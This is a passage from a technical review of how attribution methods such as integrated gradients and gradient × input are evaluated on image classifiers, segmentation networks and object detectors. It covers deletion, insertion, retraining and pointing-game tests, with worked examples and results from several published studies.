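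Rescaling attribution maps before scoring them can hide large differences in magnitude, as the white-pixel task shows. If an image has 100 white pixels, each stored as 1, the remainder after dividing by 30 is 10. The network's slope here is 1, so gradient × input gives every white pixel 1, for a total of 100. Exact IG gives each of them 0.1, for a total of 10. After rescaling, the two maps are identical and both get a perfect score, although the gradient × input values were ten times as large.

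A tester could use Zhang and colleagues' networks to check the size of attributions by leaving out the rescaling, but would first have to decide which size is correct. As with the product $x_1 x_2$, gradient × input matches the effect of removing one pixel, which lowers the output from 10 to 9, while the IG total matches the effect of removing all the pixels.

### From constructed tests to large networks

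A method's failures on these models generalize more readily to other models than its successes do. Zhang and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of models only if it passes on every model in the class, so a single failure is enough to refute a claim of faithfulness. IG with a black baseline could plausibly fail on other models too, because the failure requires only a network that responds unpredictably to black. Zhang and colleagues also found that different baselines highlighted different objects on a trained VGG16, although the correct attributions for that model were not known.

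The scores transfer much less well to other models. One of the hand-built networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which makes it about as large as a small trained network, but its detectors switch on unusually abruptly. The detector for the colour (255, 127, 0) outputs zero for the first 99.7% of the line from the background colour to that colour. Trained networks may respond over a wider range, so they may need a different number of IG steps. Clark and colleagues and Katakam used trained networks, but only small ones on artificial tasks.

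Of the four benchmarks, DiFull and the grid pointing game are closest to practical use because they use full-size ImageNet classifiers. But they test convolutional networks on artificial grids, and none of the four covers transformers or object detectors. Developers can apply DiFull's construction to their own convolutional classifier to check whether their attribution method, including any smoothing or resizing, gives attribution to regions that cannot affect the output.

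## Tests that remove pixels from the images given to classifiers

Testers can use removal tests to evaluate attribution maps from an ordinary trained classifier, where the correct map is unknown and benchmarks with known answers cannot be used. The tester alters the pixels that a method ranks highest, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

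A deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of an image from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first few per cent with a neutral value, often the average colour of the dataset.
3. Run the network on the changed image and record its output for the class.
4. Repeat with more pixels, plot the outputs as a curve and compute the area under it.

If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area is small. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Here is an invented example with five measurements per curve:

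| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, by attribution | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, by attribution | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, and each strip's area is its width times the average of its two end values. For the first row this gives

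$$0.25 \times (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325.$$

The random order serves as a control. If a method's deletion area is no smaller than the control's, the test gives no evidence that the method's ranking contains information about the network.

Many papers call deletion "pixel flipping" or "most relevant first", and they also use a version that removes the least relevant pixels first. That version produces the same images as insertion, because restoring the top 25% of pixels on a blank image gives the same picture as removing the bottom 75%. The areas under the two curves are therefore equal if the tester covers the full range with the same replacement colour. They can differ if the tester stops partway, as many do.

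### The order is all that counts

If all attributions are positive, squaring them leaves their order unchanged, so the deletion and insertion scores stay the same. But a feature computed from the map can change a lot. Suppose a detector's box contains one cell with an attribution of 0.8, and two cells outside it have 0.3 and 0.2. The share inside the box, as *XC* computes it, is 0.8 / 1.3, or 62%. After squaring, the values are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.04. The threshold of 0.1 then discards both outside cells, and the share rises to 100%.

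Multiplying every value in one image's map by 100 doesn't change the scores either. A good score is therefore evidence that a method finds the right pixels within an image, but not that a value of 0.3 means the same thing to a downstream model on two different images.

Some tests also discard the sign of the attributions. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) ranks pixels by the magnitude of their attributions, so pixels that are strong evidence against the class are removed early, along with those that are strong evidence for it. Yet removing evidence against the class should raise the classifier's output for that class.

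### Comparing sums with changes in the output

Ancona and colleagues' test, sensitivity-$n$, uses the attributions' values as well as their order. It starts from the requirement, already discussed, that the attributions of any set $S$ of $n$ input values should add up to the drop in output when those values become zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0}).$$

Neither gradient × input nor IG can fully meet this requirement on a nonlinear model, so the test measures how close they come. The tester draws many random sets of $n$ pixels, computes both sides of the equation for each set, and reports the correlation between them. Repeating this for different $n$ shows whether a method works better for small or large sets.

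The model $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ at $(3, 2, 1)$ is small enough to check every set:

| Values set to zero | Drop in output | Sum of gradient × input | Sum of IG, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| All three | 7 | 13 | 7 |

As with $x_1 x_2$ alone, gradient × input is exact for single values and IG is exact for the full set. For pairs, both are wrong by 2 on average. The better method therefore depends on how many pixels the user wants to sum over.

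Correlation ignores a common scale factor and a constant offset, so it misses some of these errors. For single values it is 1 for both methods, although IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ only half the actual drop. For pairs it is −1 for both, although gradient × input is exactly right for two of the three. Sensitivity-$n$ as a correlation therefore tests the relative size of the sums within one image. Someone who needs the amounts themselves should also record the average absolute difference between the attribution sums and the actual drops.

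### Unfamiliar images and retraining

All these tests share the weakness that the output may fall only because the altered picture is strange, and not because it has lost evidence for the class. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the training data, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that the sharp contrasts at the edges of the replaced pixels can change the output by themselves. The replacement colour also matters, for the same reason that a black baseline gave misleading IG attributions on the hand-built colour network.

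Hooker and colleagues responded in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels with grey in both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with grey pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information about the class. Hooker and colleagues used ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food.

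Nielsen and colleagues object that the attributions describe the original network, while the accuracy is measured on a retrained one. In the earlier example of two pixels that always match, if the original network computes $2x_1$, a faithful method gives $x_1$ all the attribution. After $x_1$ is removed, the new network can learn $2x_2$ and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the attribution as a mistake. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels can replace the removed ones, which depends on the data.

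The holes can also contain information. If a method removes the exact outline of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise birds by the shape of the hole, much as the second network in L2X could read a digit from the position of one pixel. Accuracy then stays high, and the method scores poorly even though it found the bird. Duan and colleagues report that Rong and colleagues blamed this leak for contradictory ROAR rankings and designed ROAD, which makes the holes harder to see by filling each removed pixel with a linear estimate plus noise. Duan and colleagues object that the network still receives the filled-in values as input, and they may not be neutral for it.

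Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing five methods at five removal levels requires training 25 new networks, and more if the training runs are repeated to check for chance differences between them.

### Small steps instead of removal

Nielsen and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the two tests gave contradictory results. They removed or restored up to 45% of the pixels in steps of 5%, replacing removed pixels with the channel averages. On an ordinary ResNet-18, every method except Grad-CAM beat the random control on deletion, but only Grad-CAM beat it on insertion.

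They therefore proposed a test, EvalAttAI, that removes nothing. It adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image, again and again, and records how quickly accuracy falls:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon\, a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

A map counts as more faithful if it produces a faster fall, and random noise serves as the control map. The table ranks each of our three methods among the six in the comparison. The three numbers in each cell are the ranks for an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents the uncertainty in its weights.

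| Test on CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5, 6, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Insertion | 2, 2, 3 | 5, 3, 2 | 6, 6, 5 |
| EvalAttAI | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 5 |

Integrated gradients (IG) ranks near the top on the deletion test and near the bottom on the insertion test. Nielsen and colleagues also ran a third test, EvalAttAI, on three sets of medical images. On EvalAttAI, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise, while gradient × input, IG, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM did not. Based on this evidence, Nielsen and colleagues recommend the plain gradient as the main attribution method.

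That recommendation goes too far for anyone who wants to measure contributions, because the test favours the gradient by construction. For a small step, the change in the output is approximately

$$f(x + \varepsilon a) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i g_i(x)\, a_i,$$

and among all maps of the same length, the one that points along the gradient changes the output most. Consider the linear model $x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 0)$. The second input is zero and adds nothing to the output, so gradient × input and IG from zero correctly give $(1, 0)$. The plain gradient is $(1, 1)$. A step of length 0.1 along $(1, 1)$ changes the output by 0.141, and a step of the same length along $(1, 0)$ changes it by only 0.1, so the two methods with the right contributions lose. EvalAttAI measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, for which the gradient is the right tool.

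The formula also doesn't scale all maps to the same length, so a method with larger values moves the image further and could do better for that reason alone.

### Rankings that change with the setting

Duan and colleagues tested how much the ranking of attribution methods depends on the network and the images. They compared eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite and aerial photographs, food, everyday objects, and places). For each of 13 network-dataset pairs, they ran one test that removed the most relevant pixels first and one that removed the least relevant first, which gave 26 test cases. They calculated the rank correlation between the rankings from different cases and counted correlations above 0.8 as strong.

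| What changes between the two cases | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Most or least relevant pixels first | 0 of 9 |

Filling in the removed pixels with ROAD's method did not help, and no two rankings of the methods correlated strongly in the four cases tested. The ranking was much more stable within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on the aerial photographs, the order after 200 passes through the data was almost the same as after 100. A developer can therefore compare methods on an early version of a network with some confidence, but cannot rely on a ranking from a paper that used a different network.

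Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one score per method, which they call Meta-Rank. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a fraction $P$ of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}.$$

For example, a method that won 20 of 26 cases against another would score 1.2 higher, using natural logarithms. The eight scores solve these equations for all pairs.

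| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 |
| IG | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Gradient × input ranks first, but only narrowly, as its lead over IG corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases. IG's lead over the plain gradient corresponds to winning about 89%. This order is the reverse of EvalAttAI's, but the two results are compatible. Replacing a pixel outright is a large change, and its effect depends on both the slope and how far the pixel's value is from the replacement. Gradient × input and IG take a distance of this kind into account, unlike the plain gradient.

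Ten of the 26 cases come from the aerial photographs, so that dataset influences the overall scores more than the others do. LRP's fifth place is odd, since its ε form is the same calculation as gradient × input on a ReLU network. The gap between the two methods must come from a different LRP rule or from details of the software, such as how it handles batch normalisation. A user's own software may therefore produce different numbers for a method with the same name.

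### How much of the attribution falls on the object

The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object that human annotators marked. The score is the share of images with a hit. The energy version uses the whole map and measures the share of the attribution that falls inside the object. This share is similar to the share inside the box from *XC*, so the energy version is the evaluation that most resembles an actual downstream feature. The two versions can rank maps differently. If the object covers the first two of four pixels, a map of 5, 1, 3, 3 is a hit with an energy score of 50%, while a map of 3, 3, 4, 0 is a miss with an energy score of 60%.

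Ties can inflate scores in the pointing game, which tests whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares attribution methods on classifiers, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for highest lies on the object. KernelSHAP perturbs whole patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same value. It scored 96% on a vision transformer under this rule, but fell below several other methods when the test drew one pixel at random from the highest patch.

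Neither version tests faithfulness directly. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a faithful map must place some attribution on the water, which lowers its score. An evenly spread map gets an energy score equal to the object's share of the image area, so 55% is a poor result for an object that fills half the picture.

### Results from 2026 on transformers and convolutional networks

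*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient × input and IG on four vision transformers. Three were trained on labelled images and one, DINO, was trained without labels. The energy scores use ImageNet's bounding boxes. The grid scores come from a version of the grid pointing game that Rao and colleagues used, where chance on a two-by-two grid is about 25%.

| Transformer | Grid, gradient × input | Grid, IG | Energy, gradient × input | Energy, IG |
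|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| DeiT-B | 30.3% | 36.1% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| DeiT III-B | 30.0% | 31.7% | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| DINO ViT-B | 33.3% | 37.0% | 70.0% | 72.2% |

IG scored higher in every comparison, by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points on energy and by 1.7 to 7.2 points on the grid. Both did poorly compared with DAVE, the method Wróbel and colleagues propose, which reached 51% to 66% on the grid.

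Their explanation is that the gradient of a transformer mixes two things. Attention layers multiply the input by weights that themselves depend on the input. In one dimension, such a layer is $f(x) = w(x)\,x$, with the derivative

$$f'(x) = w(x) + w'(x)\,x.$$

The first term is the weight that the layer applies to this input. The second term reflects how that weight changes with the input, and it can be large and erratic. For example, if $w(x) = x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9, gradient × input gives 18, and the first term times the input gives 9. DAVE keeps only the first term, averages it over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, and then multiplies the average by the input.

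The architecture made more difference than the choice between the two older methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG). Wróbel and colleagues also tested B-cos transformers, which replace the usual linear layers so that the weights line up with the input. For these networks, gradient × input scored about 55% on the grid and IG about 58%.

*Playing the Network Backward* also covers convolutional networks, but it includes IG and the plain gradient and leaves out gradient × input. It uses 565 images from 50 ImageNet classes, with pixel-accurate object masks instead of boxes, and takes the absolute value of every attribution. Its deletion score is the average logit as the first 5% or 20% of the pixels are removed, so a lower score is better.

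| Network | Method | Energy score | Pointing game | Logit, first 5% | Logit, first 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Plain gradient | 41.1% | 36.1% | 8.45 | 8.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | IG | 45.8% | 51.3% | 8.37 | 7.93 |
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 52.2% | 73.8% | 14.47 | 10.96 |
| VGG-16 | IG | 55.0% | 77.0% | 15.39 | 11.89 |

On VGG-16, IG put more attribution on the object than the plain gradient did, but it did worse on deletion. This may be because the IG maps use a black baseline, while the deletion test replaces pixels with an average value. Black pixels therefore get no attribution, even though turning them grey may affect the classifier's output.

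The ε form of LRP did better than IG on VGG-16 in all four columns, with an energy score of 61.3% and logits of 12.63 and 8.61. The comparison used a stabilising constant ε of 0.5, which damps the contribution of weakly active neurons, so these maps are not identical to gradient × input. The result is therefore only weak evidence that gradient × input might also do well in this test.

A method that scores better than another on localisation can still score worse on deletion. On ViT-B/16, the version of the paper's own method tuned for localisation had the best energy score, 71.1%, compared with 64.4% for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. In the deletion test, where a lower logit is better, the logit over the first 20% of pixels was 7.48 for the paper's method and 6.43 for AttnLRP.

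The same paper checks whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. It replaces the weights of all convolutional and linear layers with random values and computes the rank correlation between the old and new maps, again using absolute values. A map that reflects the learned weights should change completely, giving a correlation near zero.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
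| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| IG | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Part of the IG map remains without the learned weights. A likely reason is the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which makes pixels far from the baseline stand out in any network. Gradient × input has a similar factor and probably behaves the same way. The factor is correct for measuring contributions, but a downstream model trained on these maps may pick up some information about the image's brightness as well as the network.

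### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so an attribution has to explain a whole region. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, take the average probability of the class inside the object's mask as the output. They then run two deletion tests. One replaces the top 20% of pixels inside the mask, and the other replaces the top 20% outside it. Each test records the relative drop in the output, and the ratio of their sizes is the leakage:

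$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|\text{relative drop from outside pixels}|}{|\text{relative drop from inside pixels}|}.$$

If the output falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the first test and from 0.8 to 0.72 in the second, the relative drops are 0.5 and 0.1 and the leakage is 0.2. Sakib and colleagues treat a large drop from outside pixels as undesirable, but if a network uses the surroundings, such a drop would accurately reflect that.

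The tests covered three networks and two datasets, Pascal VOC and SBD. The four attribution methods did not include IG or gradient × input on pixels, but one of them, Seg-XRes-CAM, applies gradient × input to a hidden layer by multiplying the layer's activations by their gradients, element by element. It was the fastest method and the most stable under small changes to the image. A method that masks squares of a grid and measures the drop in the output did best on deletion, as expected, because the deletion test uses almost the same operation.

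Sakib and colleagues' own method combines the two kinds of map. It beat Seg-XRes-CAM on deletion inside the mask in all 17 runs, but the extra masking makes it much slower. They report no significance tests. The methods again ranked differently on insertion, where Seg-Grad-CAM scored best. Seg-Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the layer and produces broader maps. For this reason, they use insertion only as a supplementary check.

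## Comparisons on object detectors

A classifier outputs one set of class scores per image. A detector computes class scores and box coordinates for hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, then discards most of them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *PhaseWin* that detectors are harder to explain than classifiers because the result depends on class, location, confidence and post-processing together. An attribution method needs a single number to attribute, so anyone using detector attributions as features first has to choose that number.

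### Choosing one number for one detection

Each candidate box comes from a fixed slot in the network's output. In many convolutional detectors, a slot belongs to an anchor, a preset box with a certain position and size. In a detection transformer, it belongs to a query, a learned vector that the network turns into one prediction. Each slot has a score for every class and four numbers that define the box. The software drops candidates with low scores, and many detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily.

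The gradient does not pass through these selection steps. It describes how pixels affect the surviving slot's score, but not how they affected the discarded boxes. Suppose two slots on the same car score 0.80 and 0.79. If slight noise reverses their order, the other box survives and the attributions belong to a different output. A feature computed from them can change sharply even though the reported box and score have hardly changed.

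Faster R-CNN's first stage proposes regions, and its second stage classifies and adjusts them. Many implementations add another break in the gradient by blocking it at the proposals' coordinates, so the attributions leave out how a pixel shifted the proposals.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022), in *DExT*, compute five maps per detection. One is for the logit of the highest-scoring class, and the other four are for the box's left, top, right and bottom edges. Before taking the gradient, they convert the network's raw box outputs to positions in the image. This matters for anyone who compares attributions between detections. In a typical anchor-based detector, the left edge is

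$$x_{\min} = x_a + t_x w_a - \tfrac{1}{2} w_a e^{t_w},$$

where $x_a$ and $w_a$ are the anchor's centre and width, and $t_x$ and $t_w$ are raw outputs. Raising $t_x$ by 0.1 moves the edge by 4% of the image width for an anchor that covers 40% of it, but by only 1% for an anchor that covers 10%. Attributions of the raw output would treat the two shifts as equal.

Attributions for a box edge also mean something different from those for a class score. A positive attribution for the left edge means that a pixel moved the edge to the right, which is not evidence for or against the object. With IG from a black baseline, the attributions sum to the difference between the edge's position on the image and its position from the same slot on a black image. If these positions are 0.30 and 0.25, the total is 0.05 however clearly the object is visible. A rule that keeps only positive values, like the one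 in *XC*, would therefore make little sense for box edges.

IG must follow the same slot along the whole line from the baseline to the image. The slot has outputs on the black image too, even though the detector would report nothing there. If a program instead looked up the best detection at every step, the left edge could jump from 0.30 to 0.45 when a different slot had the best detection. The gradients would not include that jump, so the sum of the attributions would be off by 0.15.

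The number of outputs also multiplies the computation. For all five maps of 20 detections, gradient × input takes one forward pass and 100 backward passes, while IG with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 5,000 backward passes. Tran and colleagues keep the cost down in their detector experiment by explaining only the single most confident detection. If $z_{i,c}$ is the logit of class $c$ in slot $i$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns a logit into a probability, their target is

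$$f(x) = z_{i^*,c^*}(x), \qquad (i^*, c^*) = \arg\max_{i,c}\, \sigma\big(z_{i,c}(x)\big).$$

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, avoid the problem of post-processing by treating the whole detector as a black box. They mask parts of the image, run the detector and compare every box $d_j$ in its final output with the original detection $d_t$:

$$f = \max_j \; \mathrm{IoU}(d_t, d_j) \cdot s(d_j),$$

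where $s(d_j)$ is the score of $d_j$ for the original class. If a masked image yields two boxes with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.5 and scores of 0.6 and 0.8, $f$ is the larger of 0.54 and 0.40. This number includes the effects of suppression, but it requires thousands of detector runs because no gradient is available.

When a detection is false, the user also has to choose which class to explain. In one *DExT* example, EfficientDet-D0 labels a dog as a cat, and the user can compute attributions for either class. In deployment the true class is unknown, so a feature has to use the predicted class or another class chosen from the detector's scores.

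### DExT: four methods on three detectors

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested SSD512, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0 on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0 predict boxes in a single stage. The four attribution methods were IG and guided backpropagation, each with and without SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that passes a signal back through each ReLU only if the neuron was active and the signal is positive. SmoothGrad averages a method's maps over several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

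The deletion and insertion tests measured seven quantities as the pixels changed: the probability of the predicted class, the IoU with the original box, the distance the box moved, its width, its height, and the two coordinates of its top left corner. The tests measured each quantity in two settings. The single-box setting follows the original slot regardless of its score. The realistic setting searches the detector's final output for a box of the same class with an IoU above 0.9. If there is none, the class probability counts as zero.

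The two settings can give very different results for the same image. Suppose that after some deletions the slot still has a class probability of 0.6, but its box has shifted modestly, giving an IoU of 0.85 with the original. The single-box setting records 0.6. Unless another box matches, the realistic setting records 0, the same score as if the object had disappeared.

The published ranking uses class probability and IoU, each with deletion and insertion and in both settings, which makes eight tests per detector. Adding up a method's ranks gives 8 at best and 32 at worst:

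| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation, smoothed | IG | IG, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 19 | 12 | 32 | 17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 15 | 13 | 31 | 21 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 21 | 16 | 29 | 14 |

These sums use 4 in place of one printed rank of 7, which is an obvious misprint because the paper compares only four methods. The paper also ranks plain guided backpropagation first overall for Faster R-CNN, although its rule of adding ranks would put the smoothed version first. Neither error affects IG, which came last on every detector and in 20 of the 24 individual tests.

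The results for EfficientDet-D0 also compare IG with the plain gradient. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that guided backpropagation acts like the plain gradient on this network, which has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation ranked above IG in six of the eight tests. IG did better in both deletion tests of class probability, which most resemble the deletion tests on classifiers.

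Smoothing improved IG's rank in all 24 tests and guided backpropagation's in 16, so much of IG's weakness here may be noise in individual pixels. A deletion test penalises such noise, but some of it may cancel in a sum over a box. IG's last place is therefore stronger evidence against using single pixels than against using sums.

SmoothGrad has its own drawback for numerical features. If the baseline stays fixed, smoothed IG attributions sum to the average output over the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline. For a detection with a logit of 4, an average of 3.2 over the noisy copies and −1 at the baseline, they sum to 4.2 instead of 5. The difference varies with how sensitive each detection is to noise. Smoothing can also take up to ten minutes, according to a warning in the interactive version of the toolkit.

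The ranks do not show how far apart the methods were, and Padmanabhan and colleagues remark that all four perform similarly when all the detectors are considered together. The comparison also lacks a random pixel order as a control. SSD512 was the best explained detector under every method, which Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect is due to its simpler design. Another possible reason is that detectors differ in how quickly their scores drop when pixels are missing, regardless of which pixels they are.

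The maps of the four edges did about equally well for the box, and no method was clearly best at both class and box across the detectors. With guided backpropagation on EfficientDet-D0, a map merged from the class and box maps did better at lowering the class probability than the class map alone.

In a user study, 52 people, including researchers, engineers and office secretaries, compared pairs of maps for the same detection. They preferred smoothed guided backpropagation for SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, and smoothed IG for Faster R-CNN. Each person answered seven questions, giving 364 answers across six pairs of methods and three detectors, or about 20 for each combination. The preferences measure plausibility, which is not useful for a downstream model. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences are subjective and may not match what the detector used.

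### Maps from detectors with random weights

Padmanabhan and colleagues (2023) applied the random-weights check, described earlier for classifiers, to the same three detectors and four methods. They randomised the weights progressively from the last layers and compared the maps for 15 COCO images. They then scored each combination of detector and method by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomised detector's map still traced edges or showed artefacts. The maximum score was 7, for a map that changed in every way it should.

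| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without smoothing | IG, with or without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

On SSD512, the random detector's maps still followed the edges of objects. On Faster R-CNN, the maps had a checkerboard pattern, and with guided backpropagation they stayed similar even when all the weights were random.

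The paper draws inconsistent conclusions from these results. In the results section, every method passes because all the maps changed to some extent. In the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes, while SSD512's maps are insensitive to the weights and Faster R-CNN's fail because of the checkerboard. The scores support a conclusion between these two, since only guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN clearly fails. IG did no worse than guided backpropagation on any detector, whereas it ranked last more than once in *DExT*. But the scores are visual and come from only 15 images, so they are weak evidence for small differences.

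In a second check, Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised the training data. They trained one SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with the correct labels, and another with random labels and noisy boxes. No attribution method failed the check, although for some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity. The researchers did not run this check on the COCO detectors, so their claim that EfficientDet-D0 passes both checks goes beyond their experiments.

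The numbers printed beside the maps show that, for the three objects shown with smoothed IG, the largest attribution in one detector's map was more than ten trillion times the largest in the other's. Each map has its own colour scale from 0 to 1, so the colours hide this difference. A program that read the raw values would receive inputs on very different scales from the two detectors.

The checkerboard is the more serious problem when attributions are used as features. If a regular pattern covers the whole image, the share of attribution inside a box is roughly the box's share of the image area. A box that covers 10% of the image would get about 0.1 whether the detection is right or wrong. This could still help a downstream model if, say, small boxes are more often false. But the model could get the box's area without any attributions.

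Developers can test their own features the same way. They can keep the boxes and slots from the trained detector, compute the attributions once with the trained weights and once with random ones, and train the downstream model on each set. If the features from random weights do as well, the useful information comes from the image or the box rather than from what the detector learned.

### BSED: irrelevant pixels and completeness

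Kuroki and Yamasaki tested two properties that matter directly for numerical use, namely whether irrelevant pixels get an attribution of zero and whether the attributions add up to the score. Their own method, BSED, approximates Shapley values for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, with masked patches set to black. For patch $i$, it compares the average detection score over random masks that leave the patch visible with the average over masks that hide it:

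$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\bar f_k(i \text{ visible}) - \bar f_k(i \text{ hidden})}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is the number of pixels in a patch, so that each pixel gets an equal share of the patch's effect. The index $k$ is the masking level. With $K = 4$, the four levels leave 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image visible on average. At 6,000 masks per level, one map takes 24,000 detector runs, or 174 seconds on the graphics card used.

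They masked one patch at a time and counted its pixels as irrelevant if the detection score changed by less than 0.005. The measure is the average absolute attribution on these patches. For the completeness gap, they took the absolute value and assumed that a black image scores zero. The table gives the results for YOLOv5s, a small single-stage detector, on a tenth of COCO's validation images.

| Method | Attribution on irrelevant patches | Completeness gap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Energy in box |
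|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.140 | not reported | 0.142 | 0.496 | 21.5% |
| E2X | 0.016 | not reported | 0.094 | 0.330 | 13.1% |
| CRP | 0.008 | not reported | 0.177 | 0.461 | 16.6% |
| D-RISE | 0.330 | not reported | 0.035 | 0.636 | 20.5% |
| BSED, $K = 1$ | 0.0000025 | 0.511 | 0.037 | 0.642 | 21.1% |
| BSED, $K = 4$ | 0.0000014 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.667 | 24.4% |

CRP is a form of LRP that subtracts the relevance for competing classes. D-RISE adds up random masks, weighting each one by how well the detector still finds the object under it. E2X averages attributions over patches of similar pixels and can use IG or other methods to compute them, so its row is at most indirect evidence about IG.

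BSED has a far lower value than the other methods on irrelevant patches, where lower is better, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in scale. A BSED map divides a score of at most 1 among all the pixels. On an image of 600 by 450 pixels, a map that spread a score of 1 evenly would have about 0.0000037 at every pixel, relevant or not. BSED's value is smaller than that, but more than a third of it. The other methods' maps appear to be on much larger scales, so a fair comparison would first divide each map by its own average absolute attribution.

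The completeness gap is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the score. A gap of 0.184 is large when the score cannot exceed 1, and it reflects the approximation's error, since exact Shapley values would leave no gap. On Pascal VOC, another dataset of photographs, the gap was 0.176. Kuroki and Yamasaki omitted the other methods' gaps because they considered them excessive, so the study gives no measured gap for any gradient method. IG would be complete for a slot's logit in exact arithmetic, but not for the study's detection score, which has no usable gradient.

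The energy column gives the share of attribution inside the box. Because some methods give negative values, Kuroki and Yamasaki first rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. This step is best avoided when building such a feature, because a single negative cell can greatly change the share. For example, suppose a map of 100 cells has 3 in each of the 10 cells inside the box, −1 in one cell outside and 0 in the rest. All the positive attribution is inside the box. Rescaling changes each 3 to 1, the −1 to 0 and each of the 89 zeros to 0.25, so the share inside the box falls from 100% to 31%.

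### Newer detectors and newer methods

Tran and colleagues also compared their weighted form of IG with expected gradients on RetinaNet, a convolutional detector with anchors, and RT-DETR, a detection transformer. The comparison used 80 COCO images, six baselines and 20 integration steps. Overlap measures how much of the highest-ranked area lies on the annotated object.

| Detector | Test | Expected gradients | Weighted IG |
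|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0941 | 0.0782 |
| RetinaNet | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.3889 | 0.3983 |
| RT-DETR | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0142 | 0.0127 |
| RT-DETR | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.3659 | 0.4249 |

The weighted version did better in all four comparisons, by 2% to 17%. These figures have no measure of spread, and on RT-DETR the deletion scores differ by only 0.0015. Both scores are so low that the detector must have lost the object almost as soon as the first pixels were removed, so the test can hardly distinguish the methods. The test images also include some badly placed boxes, because a box needed an IoU of only 0.1 with an annotated object to be included. The results do not show whether attributions look different for such boxes, and a system for spotting false detections would depend on that difference.

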